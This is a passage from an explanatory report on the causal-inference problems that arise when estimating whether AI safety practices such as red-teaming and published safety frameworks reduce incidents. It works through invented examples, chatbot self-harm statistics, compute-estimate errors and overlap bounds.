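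Software can check a set of variables only against the graph that the analyst supplies. *DAGs and the do-calculus* (Grigoryan, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which an unobserved variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, but the graph omits it. The software selects the two measured common causes for adjustment, and the resulting estimate is biased.

### Variables that make the estimate worse

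Cinelli and colleagues show two ways to go wrong by following a common rule of thumb, which is to adjust for everything measured before the treatment.

*M-bias*, named after the shape of its graph, can arise when an analyst adjusts for a variable such as press coverage before release. Suppose that pressure from investors leads some companies both to hire a red team and to seek publicity. Some models also attract people who enjoy breaking chatbots, and these people generate press coverage before release and incidents after it. Coverage itself affects neither red-teaming nor incidents. It is then a collider, and the backdoor path through it stays closed unless the analyst adjusts for coverage. Among models with a lot of coverage, those without pressure from investors are more likely to have got it from the people who break chatbots. These models will have fewer red teams and more incidents,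 so adjusting for coverage will make red-teaming look more protective than it is.

The bias is often small. In Cinelli and colleagues' linear version, with all variables in standard units, four arrows of strength 0.5 produce a bias of about −0.07. Omitting an ordinary common cause with two such arrows produces a bias of 0.25. For AI records, omitting a real common cause is probably the greater danger. If coverage also caused incidents, perhaps by attracting attackers, adjusting for coverage would close one backdoor path and open another. Cinelli and colleagues call this case "damned if you do, damned if you don't", because you can't tell from the graph alone which choice has the smaller bias.

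The other problem is *bias amplification*. Suppose some government buyers insist on red-teaming, and their plans affect incidents only through red-teaming. Adjusting for those plans removes a harmless reason why only some models are red-teamed. A larger share of the remaining variation in red-teaming then comes from attention to safety, which the analyst can't measure. In a linear model, adjustment divides the existing bias by 1 − b², where b is the strength of the arrow from the buyers' plans to red-teaming. With b = 0.7, the bias nearly doubles. Such a variable is more useful as an *instrument* in a different type of study.

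Adjusting for variables from after the release is more likely to bias the estimate than adjusting for earlier ones. Cinelli and colleagues describe a study in which babies born to smokers were more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reversed. A plausible explanation is that when a non-smoker's baby has a low weight, the cause is something else, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Adjusting for emergency patches could mislead an analyst of AI models in a similar way. Red-teaming reduces the need for patches, while hidden flaws increase it and also cause incidents. A red-teamed model that still needs a patch will therefore tend to have worse flaws than other patched models. Among patched models, red-teaming will look less useful than it is, and perhaps harmful.

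Lawsuits are a bad control for another reason. They result from the incidents, so adjusting for them usually biases the size of the estimated effect. But if red-teaming has no effect, this adjustment creates no false association, so we can still use it to test whether the effect is zero.

When several sets of variables meet the criterion, the choice between them affects precision. *Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a textbook chapter by the economist Scott Cunningham, compares such sets in 1,000 simulated data sets with a true effect of 1,000. Adjusting for one variable close to the treatment gives estimates that average 999, with a standard deviation of 22. Adjusting for two direct causes of the outcome instead gives an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference is this large because those two variables explain almost all of the outcome in the simulation. No variable will explain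 AI incidents that well, but an analyst choosing between valid sets should still prefer direct causes of incidents to variables that mainly explain who hires a red team.

### Practices adopted after an incident

Incidents also lead developers to adopt safety practices. Suppose 100 developers begin the year without a red team, and 20 have an incident in the spring. In July, ten of those 20 hire a red team, and so do eight of the other 80. There are no more incidents that year. A table for the whole year will show incidents at ten of the 18 developers with a red team (56%) and ten of the 82 without one (12%). The red teams can't have caused any of these incidents, because they were all hired afterwards.

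The remedy is again to use separate variables for each year. Let A₁ and Y₁ be the practice and the incidents in the first year, and A₂ and Y₂ those in the second, with each year's practice starting before its incidents. The arrow Y₁ → A₂ then represents developers' reactions to the first year's incidents. This works only if the dates are accurate, but dates in the incident databases are often months late.

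The analyst should adjust for Y₁ when estimating the effect of A₂ on Y₂. A developer that has just had an incident is more likely to hire a red team, and it may also be more likely to have another incident, perhaps because attackers have learned where the model is weak. But the analyst should not adjust for Y₁ when estimating the effect of A₁ on Y₂, because preventing an incident in the first year may be part of how the practice prevents one in the second.

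Adjustment becomes difficult when a regulator asks about the effect of keeping up the practice for both years. Didelez (2025) explains in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* that repeated treatments need different assumptions and methods because earlier treatment can affect events that then influence later treatment. First-year incidents are such events. If we don't adjust for them, they confound the effect of A₂, but if we hold them fixed, we remove part of the effect of A₁.

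Suppose that the risk of an incident in the first year is 20% with the practice and 40% without it, and that the second-year risks are as follows:

| Incident in the first year? | Second-year risk with the practice | Second-year risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 50% |
| No | 10% | 20% |

If every developer uses the practice in both years, 20% have an incident in the first year, and the second-year risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. If no developer uses it in either year, 40% have an incident in the first year, and the second-year risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. Two years of the practice reduce the second-year risk by 18 points. Ordinary adjustment would use the same share of first-year incidents for both policies. With a share of 30%, the two risks would be 16% and 29%, so the estimated reduction would be only 13 points. This estimate leaves out the five points that come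 from preventing incidents in the first year.

The calculation that gives 18 points is an example of the *g-formula*, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in the 1980s:

P(Y₂ | do(A₁ = a₁), do(A₂ = a₂)) = Σ P(Y₂ | A₁ = a₁, Y₁ = y₁, A₂ = a₂) P(Y₁ = y₁ | A₁ = a₁)

The sum runs over the two values of y₁. This formula differs from the adjustment formula in the last factor, where the share of first-year incidents depends on the first-year practice. With real records, the analyst would also have to adjust for scale and the other common causes in both years, and attention to safety could confound each year's decision.

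Recording the date of each variable also keeps an analyst from defining the treatment badly. Didelez points out that no trial could assign people to be "former smokers", because it would have to randomize their past. "Developers that adopted red-teaming after a scandal" has the same problem. An analyst could instead take all developers that have just had an incident and compare those that start red-teaming within, say, three months with those that don't, starting follow-up at the same point for both groups.

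### Stratification, regression and weighting

The calculation for the 200 invented models used *stratification*, estimating the risk separately in each group and then averaging. This method requires no assumption about how scale and the practice combine to affect the risk, but every group must include models with and without the practice, and the models within a group must be similar in scale. If the "large" group includes both models with a million users and models with 500 million, scale would still confound the comparison within that group.

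Dividing the models into finer groups soon leaves some groups with no models. For example, three bands of compute, three of expected use, five sectors, four release years, two plans for the weights and a yes or no for earlier incidents make 720 groups. With 200 models, most would be empty.

Even with only two groups, the estimate is very uncertain. If the 200 invented models were a random sample, the 12.5-point fall would have a standard error of about 6.8 points and a 95% interval from a fall of about 26 points to a rise of about one point. One more incident among the 20 small deployments with the practice would raise the estimated risk under the practice from 22.5% to 25%.

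*Regression* reduces the need for data in every group by assuming a shape for the relationship. For the invented data, this equation reproduces all four risks, with S = 1 for large deployments:

Risk = 10% − 5% × A + 50% × S − 15% × A × S

The analyst uses the regression to predict the risk of all 200 models, once with A = 1 and once with A = 0, and the averages are again 22.5% and 35%. Many analysts would leave out the last term, the *interaction*, and report the coefficient of A as the effect, which assumes that the practice lowers the risk by the same number of points at every scale. Here the simpler regression also happens to give −12.5 points, because the two groups are the same size and their splits of 80 to 20 and 20 to 80 mirror each other. If half of the small deployments had the practice, at the same risks, the average effect would still be −12.5 points but the coefficient would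 be about −10.9. Cinelli and colleagues warn that the coefficient may be an incomplete summary of the average effect when the true relationship isn't linear, and they advise returning to the adjustment formula.

Regression can also produce a number where there are no data. If the records didn't include the 20 large deployments without the practice, the equation with no interaction term would apply the five-point effect from small deployments to large ones, where the effect in this made-up example is 20 points.

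In *inverse probability weighting*, the analyst models the developers' decisions instead of the incidents. The first step is to estimate each model's *propensity score*, the probability that a model like it has the practice. Each model with the practice then gets a weight of one divided by that probability, and each model without it gets one divided by the probability of not having it. In the invented data, the 80 large deployments with the practice get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and count as 100 models with 40 incidents. The 20 small deployments with the practice get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and count as 100 models with five incidents. The total is 45 incidents in 200 models, or 22.5%. The same steps for the models without the practice give 70 in 200, or 35%.

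Weighting doesn't require an assumption about how incident risk depends on the variables being adjusted for, but it does require a correct model of how companies decide whether to adopt the practice. That could be an advantage if analysts understand why companies hire red teams better than they understand what causes incidents. However, a few unusual AI models can dominate the estimate. For example, a large deployment that lacks the practice despite a 98% chance of having it would count as 50 models.

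| Method | What the analyst has to model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stratification | Nothing beyond the choice of groups | Small or empty groups, and differences within broad ones |
| Regression | How the practice and the other variables affect incidents | A wrong shape, especially where data are missing |
| Weighting | How the other variables affect adoption of the practice | Very large weights for unusual models |

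None of the three methods can make up for a bad set of variables. Pearl stresses that propensity scores are only an efficient way to calculate the adjustment formula and can't be expected to reduce bias if the variables fail the backdoor criterion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell add that weighting on such a set may introduce more bias than the raw comparison has. If the methods give different estimates, the model may be wrong or the data sparse. Matching estimates are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because all three methods would still give 22.5% and 35% for the invented data if attention to safety had caused part of the difference.

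## How does scale distort the comparison?

In the 200-model example, adjusting for scale (S) turned an apparent 13-point rise in risk into a 12.5-point fall. The adjustment was easy because each invented deployment was either large or small. For real models, the analyst has to deal separately with expected use (U) and training compute (C).

To see the effect of use, suppose that every conversation with a chatbot has the same small chance r of leading to an incident, independently of the others. With V conversations, the expected number of incidents is rV, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−rV). Let r be one in a billion, and let red-teaming halve it:

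| Conversations | Risk without red-teaming | Risk with red-teaming | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points |
| 1 billion | 63.2% | 39.3% | 23.9 points |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |

Red-teaming works equally well in every row, but an analyst who records only whether a model had an incident would think it works best for mid-sized deployments. The 200-model example has a milder version of this problem. The practice lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in large deployments and by five in small ones, but under this formula it prevents 44% of incidents in large deployments and 51% in small ones.

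Compute affects incidents mainly through what a model can do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, cites the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. This model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. A weaker model with the same number of users couldn't contribute to that kind of harm. But capability may also prevent harm, since a model that knows more medicine should give bad medical advice less often.

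Each of these backdoor paths can distort a raw comparison of models with and without a safety practice (A):

| Path | Why it might exist | How the practice looks |
|---|---|---|
| A ← U → Y | A developer that expects many users has more to lose from a scandal, and more users mean more chances of harm | Worse than it is |
| A ← C → U → Y | More compute makes a model more capable, which attracts users | Worse than it is |
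| A ← C → attackers → Y | Criminals prefer the most capable model | Worse than it is |
| A ← C → capability → Y | A capable model can do more dangerous things, but makes fewer mistakes | Worse or better |
| A ← money → other safeguards → Y | A company that can afford a big training run can also afford red teams, monitoring and a support line | Better than it is |

Compute can also affect the practice through the law, because California's SB 53 places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Adjusting for compute and expected use blocks every path in the table except the last, which stays partly open because compute is only a rough guide to how much a company spends on its other safeguards.

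### Use after release

In the earlier hypothetical example, red-teaming attracted users to the chatbot, but a practice can also drive users away, for example if it leads to safeguards that refuse too many harmless requests. Actual use, V, is therefore at least partly a mediator, on the path A → V → Y, while expected use is a confounder.

An analyst who adjusts for actual use estimates what red-teaming would do if it didn't change how much people used the model. For the earlier chatbot, the estimate is a quarter fewer incidents per conversation, which leaves out the rise in total incidents.

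Adjusting for actual use can bias even the estimate of the effect per conversation, because actual use is also a collider. Suppose that strict filters drive some users away and a flirtatious persona attracts others. A chatbot with filters that is as popular as one without them probably has some other feature that attracts users, such as the persona, which may itself lead to harm. Among chatbots with equal use, the filters will then look less protective than they are. The analyst would also have to adjust for the persona and anything else that affects both use and incidents.

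Dividing incidents by use assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use. They may grow more slowly, for example because a developer fixes a flaw after the first report. Suppose a model with a billion conversations has ten incidents and a model with 100 million has two, so ten times the use brings only five times the incidents. The rates are then one and two incidents per 100 million conversations. If only the larger model went through red-teaming, red-teaming would appear to halve the risk even if it had no effect.

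The incident rate also changes when the mix of users changes. Suppose a chatbot has one billion conversations and 20 incidents, and a clumsy filter drives away half of the ordinary users but none of the people at risk. The chatbot still has 20 incidents, but in about 500 million conversations, so its rate has doubled even though the filter harmed nobody. A filter that instead drove the people at risk to a less careful competitor would lower this chatbot's rate without necessarily preventing any harm.

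One remedy is to count only the conversations in which the harm could occur.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They define *exposure* as the opportunity for harm, and estimate separately how exposure and harm change from year to year. In their main example, exposure is the number of conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm is the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, whether or not anybody is hurt.

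No public source counts such conversations, so the team built the figures from other numbers:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to 60%. Filling the gaps with straight lines and scaling up to all chatbots gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
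2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this percentage to all chatbots in both years gives the exposure.
3. OpenAI had also graded its models' answers in "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide. From its charts, the team took the share of undesired answers to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the exposure by these shares gives the harm.

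| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about self-harm | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an undesired answer | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired answer | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harm rose by two thirds while harm per exposure nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating". They use "escalating" when both rise and "unclassifiable" when a trend is too flat or too uncertain to call. To allow for error, they assumed that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values for all four totals. The trend was mitigating in 58.6% of the draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

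These percentages depend on rough judgements about the size of the errors. The team also drew the harm and exposure totals independently, although it had calculated the harm from the exposure. If the user numbers are 30% too high, both totals are 30% too high and the share in the last row doesn't change. An error in OpenAI's grades would change that share, because the row comes from the grades.

For the same reason, the example can't show that safeguards made chatbots safer. The team calculated the fall from 60% to 33% by averaging percentages it had put in, and did not observe it in people's lives. If the share had stayed at 60%, there would have been about 7.2 million undesired answers in 2025 instead of four million, but the example can't establish that safeguards caused the difference. Mengesha and colleagues come close to crediting safeguards with it when they attribute the decrease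 in undesired responses to "improved safeguards" and describe a mitigating trend as a sign that existing safeguards are working.

The percentages fell when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The two models differed in general abilities as well as safeguards, and a more capable model may be better at recognizing that somebody is in danger. The October change is better evidence for safeguards because OpenAI updated GPT-5 instead of replacing it, but OpenAI was still grading its own model. There is also no comparison group, because the team applied ChatGPT's grades to every other chatbot. We therefore can't tell from the figures whether chatbots with weaker safeguards improved just as much.

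Other assumptions affect the levels more than the direction. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for its test, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. It published no grades for models before GPT-4o, so the share for early 2024 is a guess. Most of the publicized suicides involve teenagers, and ChatGPT may be a poor guide to the companion services popular with them, such as Character.AI, which tend to agree with users.

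The incident databases could not have replaced this calculation. In the OECD monitor, the team found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one suicide remained for 2024 and three cases for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the count of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because of one entry for OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and another for a survey of harmful chatbot personas.

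The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Attackers don't report their attempts, and failed attacks leave few traces, so nobody knows how many opportunities for harm there were. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by counting everyone who might be a target, which they call a weak denominator. A study of red-teaming would have the same problem.

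### An index of incidents and usage

Trout and colleagues tried to find out whether AI has become safer per use across the industry. They wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven, and built two indices for 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series, each relative to its 2023 level where data exist: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits about generative AI, OpenAI's moderation figures, and Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. The spending counts twice.

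By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so incidents per use had fallen by 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%, and leaving out almost any two still gives a fall. Leaving out both the database and the lawsuits gives a sharp rise, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to missing company data for 2023.

This robustness is weaker evidence than it seems, because different series can share the same flaw. Most of them compare incidents at one set of companies with use at another, or measure use in a way that inflates its growth. For example, reasoning models process far more text to answer the same question, so measured use can rise even if people ask no more questions. The report's only comparison within one company compares OpenAI's moderation actions with ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, the actions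 grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions to messages fell by about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may hide a larger improvement. That is possible, but it is also a reason not to treat moderation actions as incidents.

Account bans are a safety practice, but a developer that starts banning more abusers will raise the incident index even if the bans prevent harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the index mixes actual harms, failed attempts and court allegations, and that three yearly values are too few to establish a trend statistically. They cautiously conclude that usage is growing much faster than incidents. This seems likely, but an industry-wide ratio can't be used to estimate the effect of a practice, since it doesn't separate models with the practice from those without it. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, and Trout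 and colleagues think the most severe incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

### Errors in measured scale

So far the analyst has known which deployments were large. Suppose that the records of the 200 invented models get scale wrong for one model in five, at random, and that everything else in them is correct. Of the 80 large deployments with the practice, 64 still appear as large, and four of the 20 small ones join them. Together these 68 models have on average 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 1 = 25.8 incidents. The other groups follow in the same way:

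| Recorded scale | Practice | Models | Average number with an incident | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 64 + 4 = 68 | 25.6 + 0.2 = 25.8 | 37.9% |
| Large | No | 16 + 16 = 32 | 9.6 + 1.6 = 11.2 | 35.0% |
| Small | Yes | 16 + 16 = 32 | 0.8 + 6.4 = 7.2 | 22.5% |
| Small | No | 64 + 4 = 68 | 6.4 + 2.4 = 8.8 | 12.9% |

The records still contain 100 large and 100 small deployments, so the adjustment formula gives each group a weight of one half:

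- With the practice everywhere: 0.5 × 37.9% + 0.5 × 22.5% = 30.2%.
- With the practice nowhere: 0.5 × 35.0% + 0.5 × 12.9% = 24.0%.

The practice now seems to raise the risk by 6.3 points, when it actually lowers it by 12.5. Half of the deployments labeled "small" with the practice are large, and those 16 models account for 6.4 of the group's 7.2 incidents. Half of those labeled "large" without the practice are small, which makes going without it look safer than it is. The analyst used the correct graph and a correct adjustment formula, so the error comes from the mislabeled deployments.

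Much smaller errors do serious damage too:

| Models with the wrong scale | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|
| None | −12.5 points |
| 1 in 20 | −5.7 points |
| 1 in 10 | −0.6 points |
| 1 in 5 | +6.3 points |
| 1 in 2 | +13.0 points, the same as the raw comparison |

An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it. If one model in five is recorded as the wrong size, the true number of large deployments in a group is the recorded number, minus a fifth of the group, divided by 0.6. This gives the correct values for the 100 models with the practice, (68 − 20) / 0.6 = 80, and for their 33 incidents, (25.8 − 6.6) / 0.6 = 32. But an analyst who believed the error rate was 15% would get an effect of −3.3 points, about a quarter of the true one.

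A second measure of scale can help estimate the error rate. If two independent measures are each wrong for one model in five, they will disagree on 32% of models (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Restricting the study to models on which they agree reduces the error rate to about 6% and changes the adjusted effect to −4.7 points, which at least has the right sign. The measures must be independent, so two websites that repeat the same company announcement would not qualify.

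Real measures of scale are usually continuous. In a linear model where scale is recorded with random errors, the share of the confounding that remains after adjustment is (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²). Here λ is the share of the variation in the recorded figures that is real, and ρ is the correlation between the practice and true scale. In the invented data, ρ is 0.6. If models typically differ in compute by a factor of ten and the compute estimates are typically off by a factor of about three, λ is 0.8 on a logarithmic scale and 28% of the confounding remains. The largest models might typically differ by only a factor of three, so a study of those models alone would have a λ of 0.5, and 61% of the confounding would remain. Restricting a study to similar models therefore reduces the true differences in scale but makes the same measurement errors matter more.

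Errors that mainly affect one type of developer can bias the estimate in the other direction. Suppose the records wrongly list ten of the 20 small deployments with the practice as large but are otherwise correct. The practice will then appear to lower the risk by about 15.4 points, because the misclassified small models are safer and lower the average risk in the large group with the practice.

### How well outsiders know compute and use

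Errors in compute can be far larger than a factor of three. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that outside estimates of training compute can be off by a factor of 30 and that half of the models in the data have no estimate. Most of the missing ones are frontier models, and no developer has published a figure for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline. Epoch AI, which makes the estimates, limits its counts of very large models to those whose compute it can estimate. An analyst who dropped models without estimates would lose many of the large deployments. In the 200-model example, a study without large deployments could find only the five-point effect in small deployments.

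Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. The same post included the company's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training.

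In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion of the news, backslashN (2026) worried about what it meant for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One commenter, who had published estimates for the Claude Opus 4 models, roughly halved a guess about their training compute. An earlier correction was also downward. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model.

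These errors are probably systematic. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. Outsiders who assume average efficiency will overestimate how much compute efficient developers use. If efficient developers also tend to adopt more safety practices, the records will list too many of their models as large, as in the case where the practice appeared to lower the risk by 15.4 points. If efficient developers tend to adopt fewer safety practices, the bias will be in the opposite direction.

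User numbers are easier to find, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices can appear more than once in OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Double counting at a constant rate wouldn't affect a comparison between two ChatGPT models, but it could affect one between ChatGPT and a service that counts differently.

### Capability and safety scores

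Even exact compute figures would not fully capture capability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its o3 but scored 137 against 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. Kaplan points out that this stage does not affect pretraining loss. Better algorithms also let newer models do more with the same compute. If developers use red teams because a model is capable, adjusting only for compute leaves some of this confounding. Adjusting for a capability score from before the red-teaming would remove more of it.

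Safety test scores are a riskier measure of how seriously a developer takes safety, because a high score may mostly reflect the model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared many language models and found that scores on several safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability and training compute. Scores on other benchmarks did not, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge.

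More recent evidence is also mixed. Trout and colleagues cite steady gains on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty across generations of frontier models, but add that consistency, robustness and predictability have improved more slowly than capability. A study that used a harmlessness score to measure a safety practice could be comparing newer, more capable models with older, weaker ones. A red-teaming contract with a start date is better evidence of what the developer did than the score.

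## What can be learned when nearly every large model has the same practices?

Backdoor adjustment only works if every group contains models with the safety practice (A) and models without it, a requirement called *overlap* or positivity. When adjusting for scale (S), this means 0 < P(A = 1 | S = s) < 1 at every scale s. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes two ways overlap can fail. In a structural violation, all models in some group are certain to have the practice, or all are certain to lack it. In a practical violation, both are possible, but the records contain few or no examples of one.

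California's SB 53 requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's guide to the act, the term covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Since the law took effect in January 2026, there has been no lawful comparison group of covered companies without a framework. This is a structural violation of positivity, the condition that companies of every kind could either have the practice or lack it.

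### How a regression fills the gap

Suppose that all 100 large deployments in the 200-model example have the practice, and that the risks stay the same:

| Deployment | Practice | Models | Models with an incident | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Large | No | 0 | – | Unknown |
| Small | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Small | No | 80 | 8 | 10% |

In the original version of this invented data set, large deployments without the practice had a risk of 60%, and the practice lowered the overall risk by 12.5 points. The analyst can no longer see the 60%, but a regression will still produce an answer. This equation reproduces all three known risks:

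Risk = 10% − 5% × A + 35% × S

The regression predicts a 45% risk for large deployments without the practice, so it estimates that the practice lowers their risk by 5 percentage points. This prediction is extrapolated from small deployments, but the output doesn't show that. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −17 to +7 points. With 100 times as many models in the same proportions, it would shrink to between −6.2 and −3.8 points, and the analyst would be very confident in a wrong answer. Adding an interaction term doesn't help, because A × S equals S for every model in these records and the software has to drop one of the two.

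Weighting also fails, but the total of the weights shows the problem. The 80 small deployments without the practice each get a weight of 1.25, so they count as 100 models when they should represent 200. Dividing their ten weighted incidents by 200 treats the missing large deployments as free of incidents, and the practice appears to raise the risk by 17.5 percentage points. Dividing by 100 assumes the missing deployments have the same incident rate as the small ones, and the apparent increase is 12.5 percentage points.

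### Worst-case bounds

The analyst can instead let the missing risk, r, be anything from 0% to 100%. If every model had the practice, the overall risk would be 22.5%, as before. If no model had it, the overall risk would be 0.5 × r + 0.5 × 10%, which lies between 5% and 55%. The effect therefore lies between 22.5 − 55 = −32.5 points and 22.5 − 5 = +17.5 points.

Susmann and colleagues' general formula gives these same bounds. Their width equals the share of models in groups without overlap, which is one half here, and more data of the same kind will not narrow them. They also assume that scale is the only confounder. Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived bounds that require neither this assumption nor overlap. For the same records, the Manski and Robins bounds run from −43.5 to +56.5 points. They are always 100 points wide and include zero.

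Bounds that rely on adjustment can exclude zero if the group without overlap is small enough. If large deployments made up a share q of all models, the upper bound would be 40q − 5(1 − q) points, which is negative when q is below one ninth. But this outcome counts each model once, and large deployments may cause most of the harm even when they are few. Counting incidents instead would account for this, but the number of incidents has no maximum, so the analyst would have to assume one to get an upper bound on harm without the practice.

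Extra assumptions narrow the range, some of them a great deal:

| Assumption about large deployments without the practice | Their risk | Effect on all models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | −32.5 to +17.5 |
| They are at least as risky as small ones without it | 10–100% | −32.5 to +12.5 |
| The practice never causes harm | 40–100% | −32.5 to −2.5 |
| It never causes harm, and their risk is at most 70% | 40–70% | −17.5 to −2.5 |
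| It lowers risk by as many points as in small deployments | 45% | −5.0 |
| It lowers the odds by the same factor | 58.5% | −11.7 |
| It lowers risk by the same proportion | 80% | −22.5 |

An analyst who assumes that the practice never causes harm has assumed most of the conclusion. The assumption also rules out the possibility that a red team's published findings help attackers. The last three rows are regressions of different shapes that all fit the known risks perfectly, so the analyst cannot choose between them by testing fit, yet the largest estimate is more than four times the smallest. The cap of 70% is a more promising assumption because evidence, such as the record of large models from before the practice became common, could support it.

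A few exceptions among the large deployments would still leave the estimate unreliable. Suppose two of the 100 lack the practice, so that each stands for 50 models in the calculation. If their true risk is 60% and their incidents are independent, there is a 16% chance that neither has an incident, which gives an estimate of +17.5 points. There is a 48% chance that exactly one does, which gives −7.5, and a 36% chance that both do, which gives −32.5. Susmann and colleagues let the analyst treat such a group as having no overlap and report bounds for it, which seems more honest than reporting any of these three numbers.

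The usual response to missing overlap is to estimate the effect only where overlap exists. Here that means small deployments, where the practice lowers the risk by five percentage points. That is enough to estimate what would happen if every remaining developer adopted the practice, because only the 80 small deployments without it would change. Expected incidents would fall from 49 to 45. The effect of large developers giving the practice up can't be estimated from these records. That effect matters because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models come close to a danger threshold.

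### Which developers have which practices

The same index covers nine leading developers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026:

| Developer | Published safety framework | Outside testing before the flagship model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Not specified |
| Z.ai | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No | No public mention |

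The overlap for frameworks disappears once an analyst adjusts for country. All five developers with a framework belong to US companies, while three of the four without one are Chinese and the fourth, Mistral, is French. For outside testing, the comparison group is even smaller, because only Z.ai confirmed that it had commissioned none.

Smaller developers vary more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve companies with a published safety framework, out of twenty that promised one in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The twelve include Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also the much smaller AI developers Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and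 Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

The definition of the practice also affects overlap. The trial protocol described earlier requires at least four weeks of outside access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was between two and three weeks. Neither would count as having the practice under the protocol, and the analyst might find no large model that did. Some practices are rare under any definition. The index found no mention of an independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine flagship models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the first assessment in which outsiders worked with a developer's internal systems took place only in March 2026.

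Grading a practice could restore some variation among the large developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found totals from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. An analyst could check whether developers with higher scores have fewer incidents. But twelve scores are a very small sample, and graders disagree. This assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A framework's text may also change without notice, and it is only a rough guide to what the company does.

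### Can open-weight and smaller developers supply the comparison?

Models without the usual practices may exist at smaller companies and at Chinese and open-weight developers, some of which, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not small. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found references to a safety framework for 15 of 30 agents and no documentation of one for ten.

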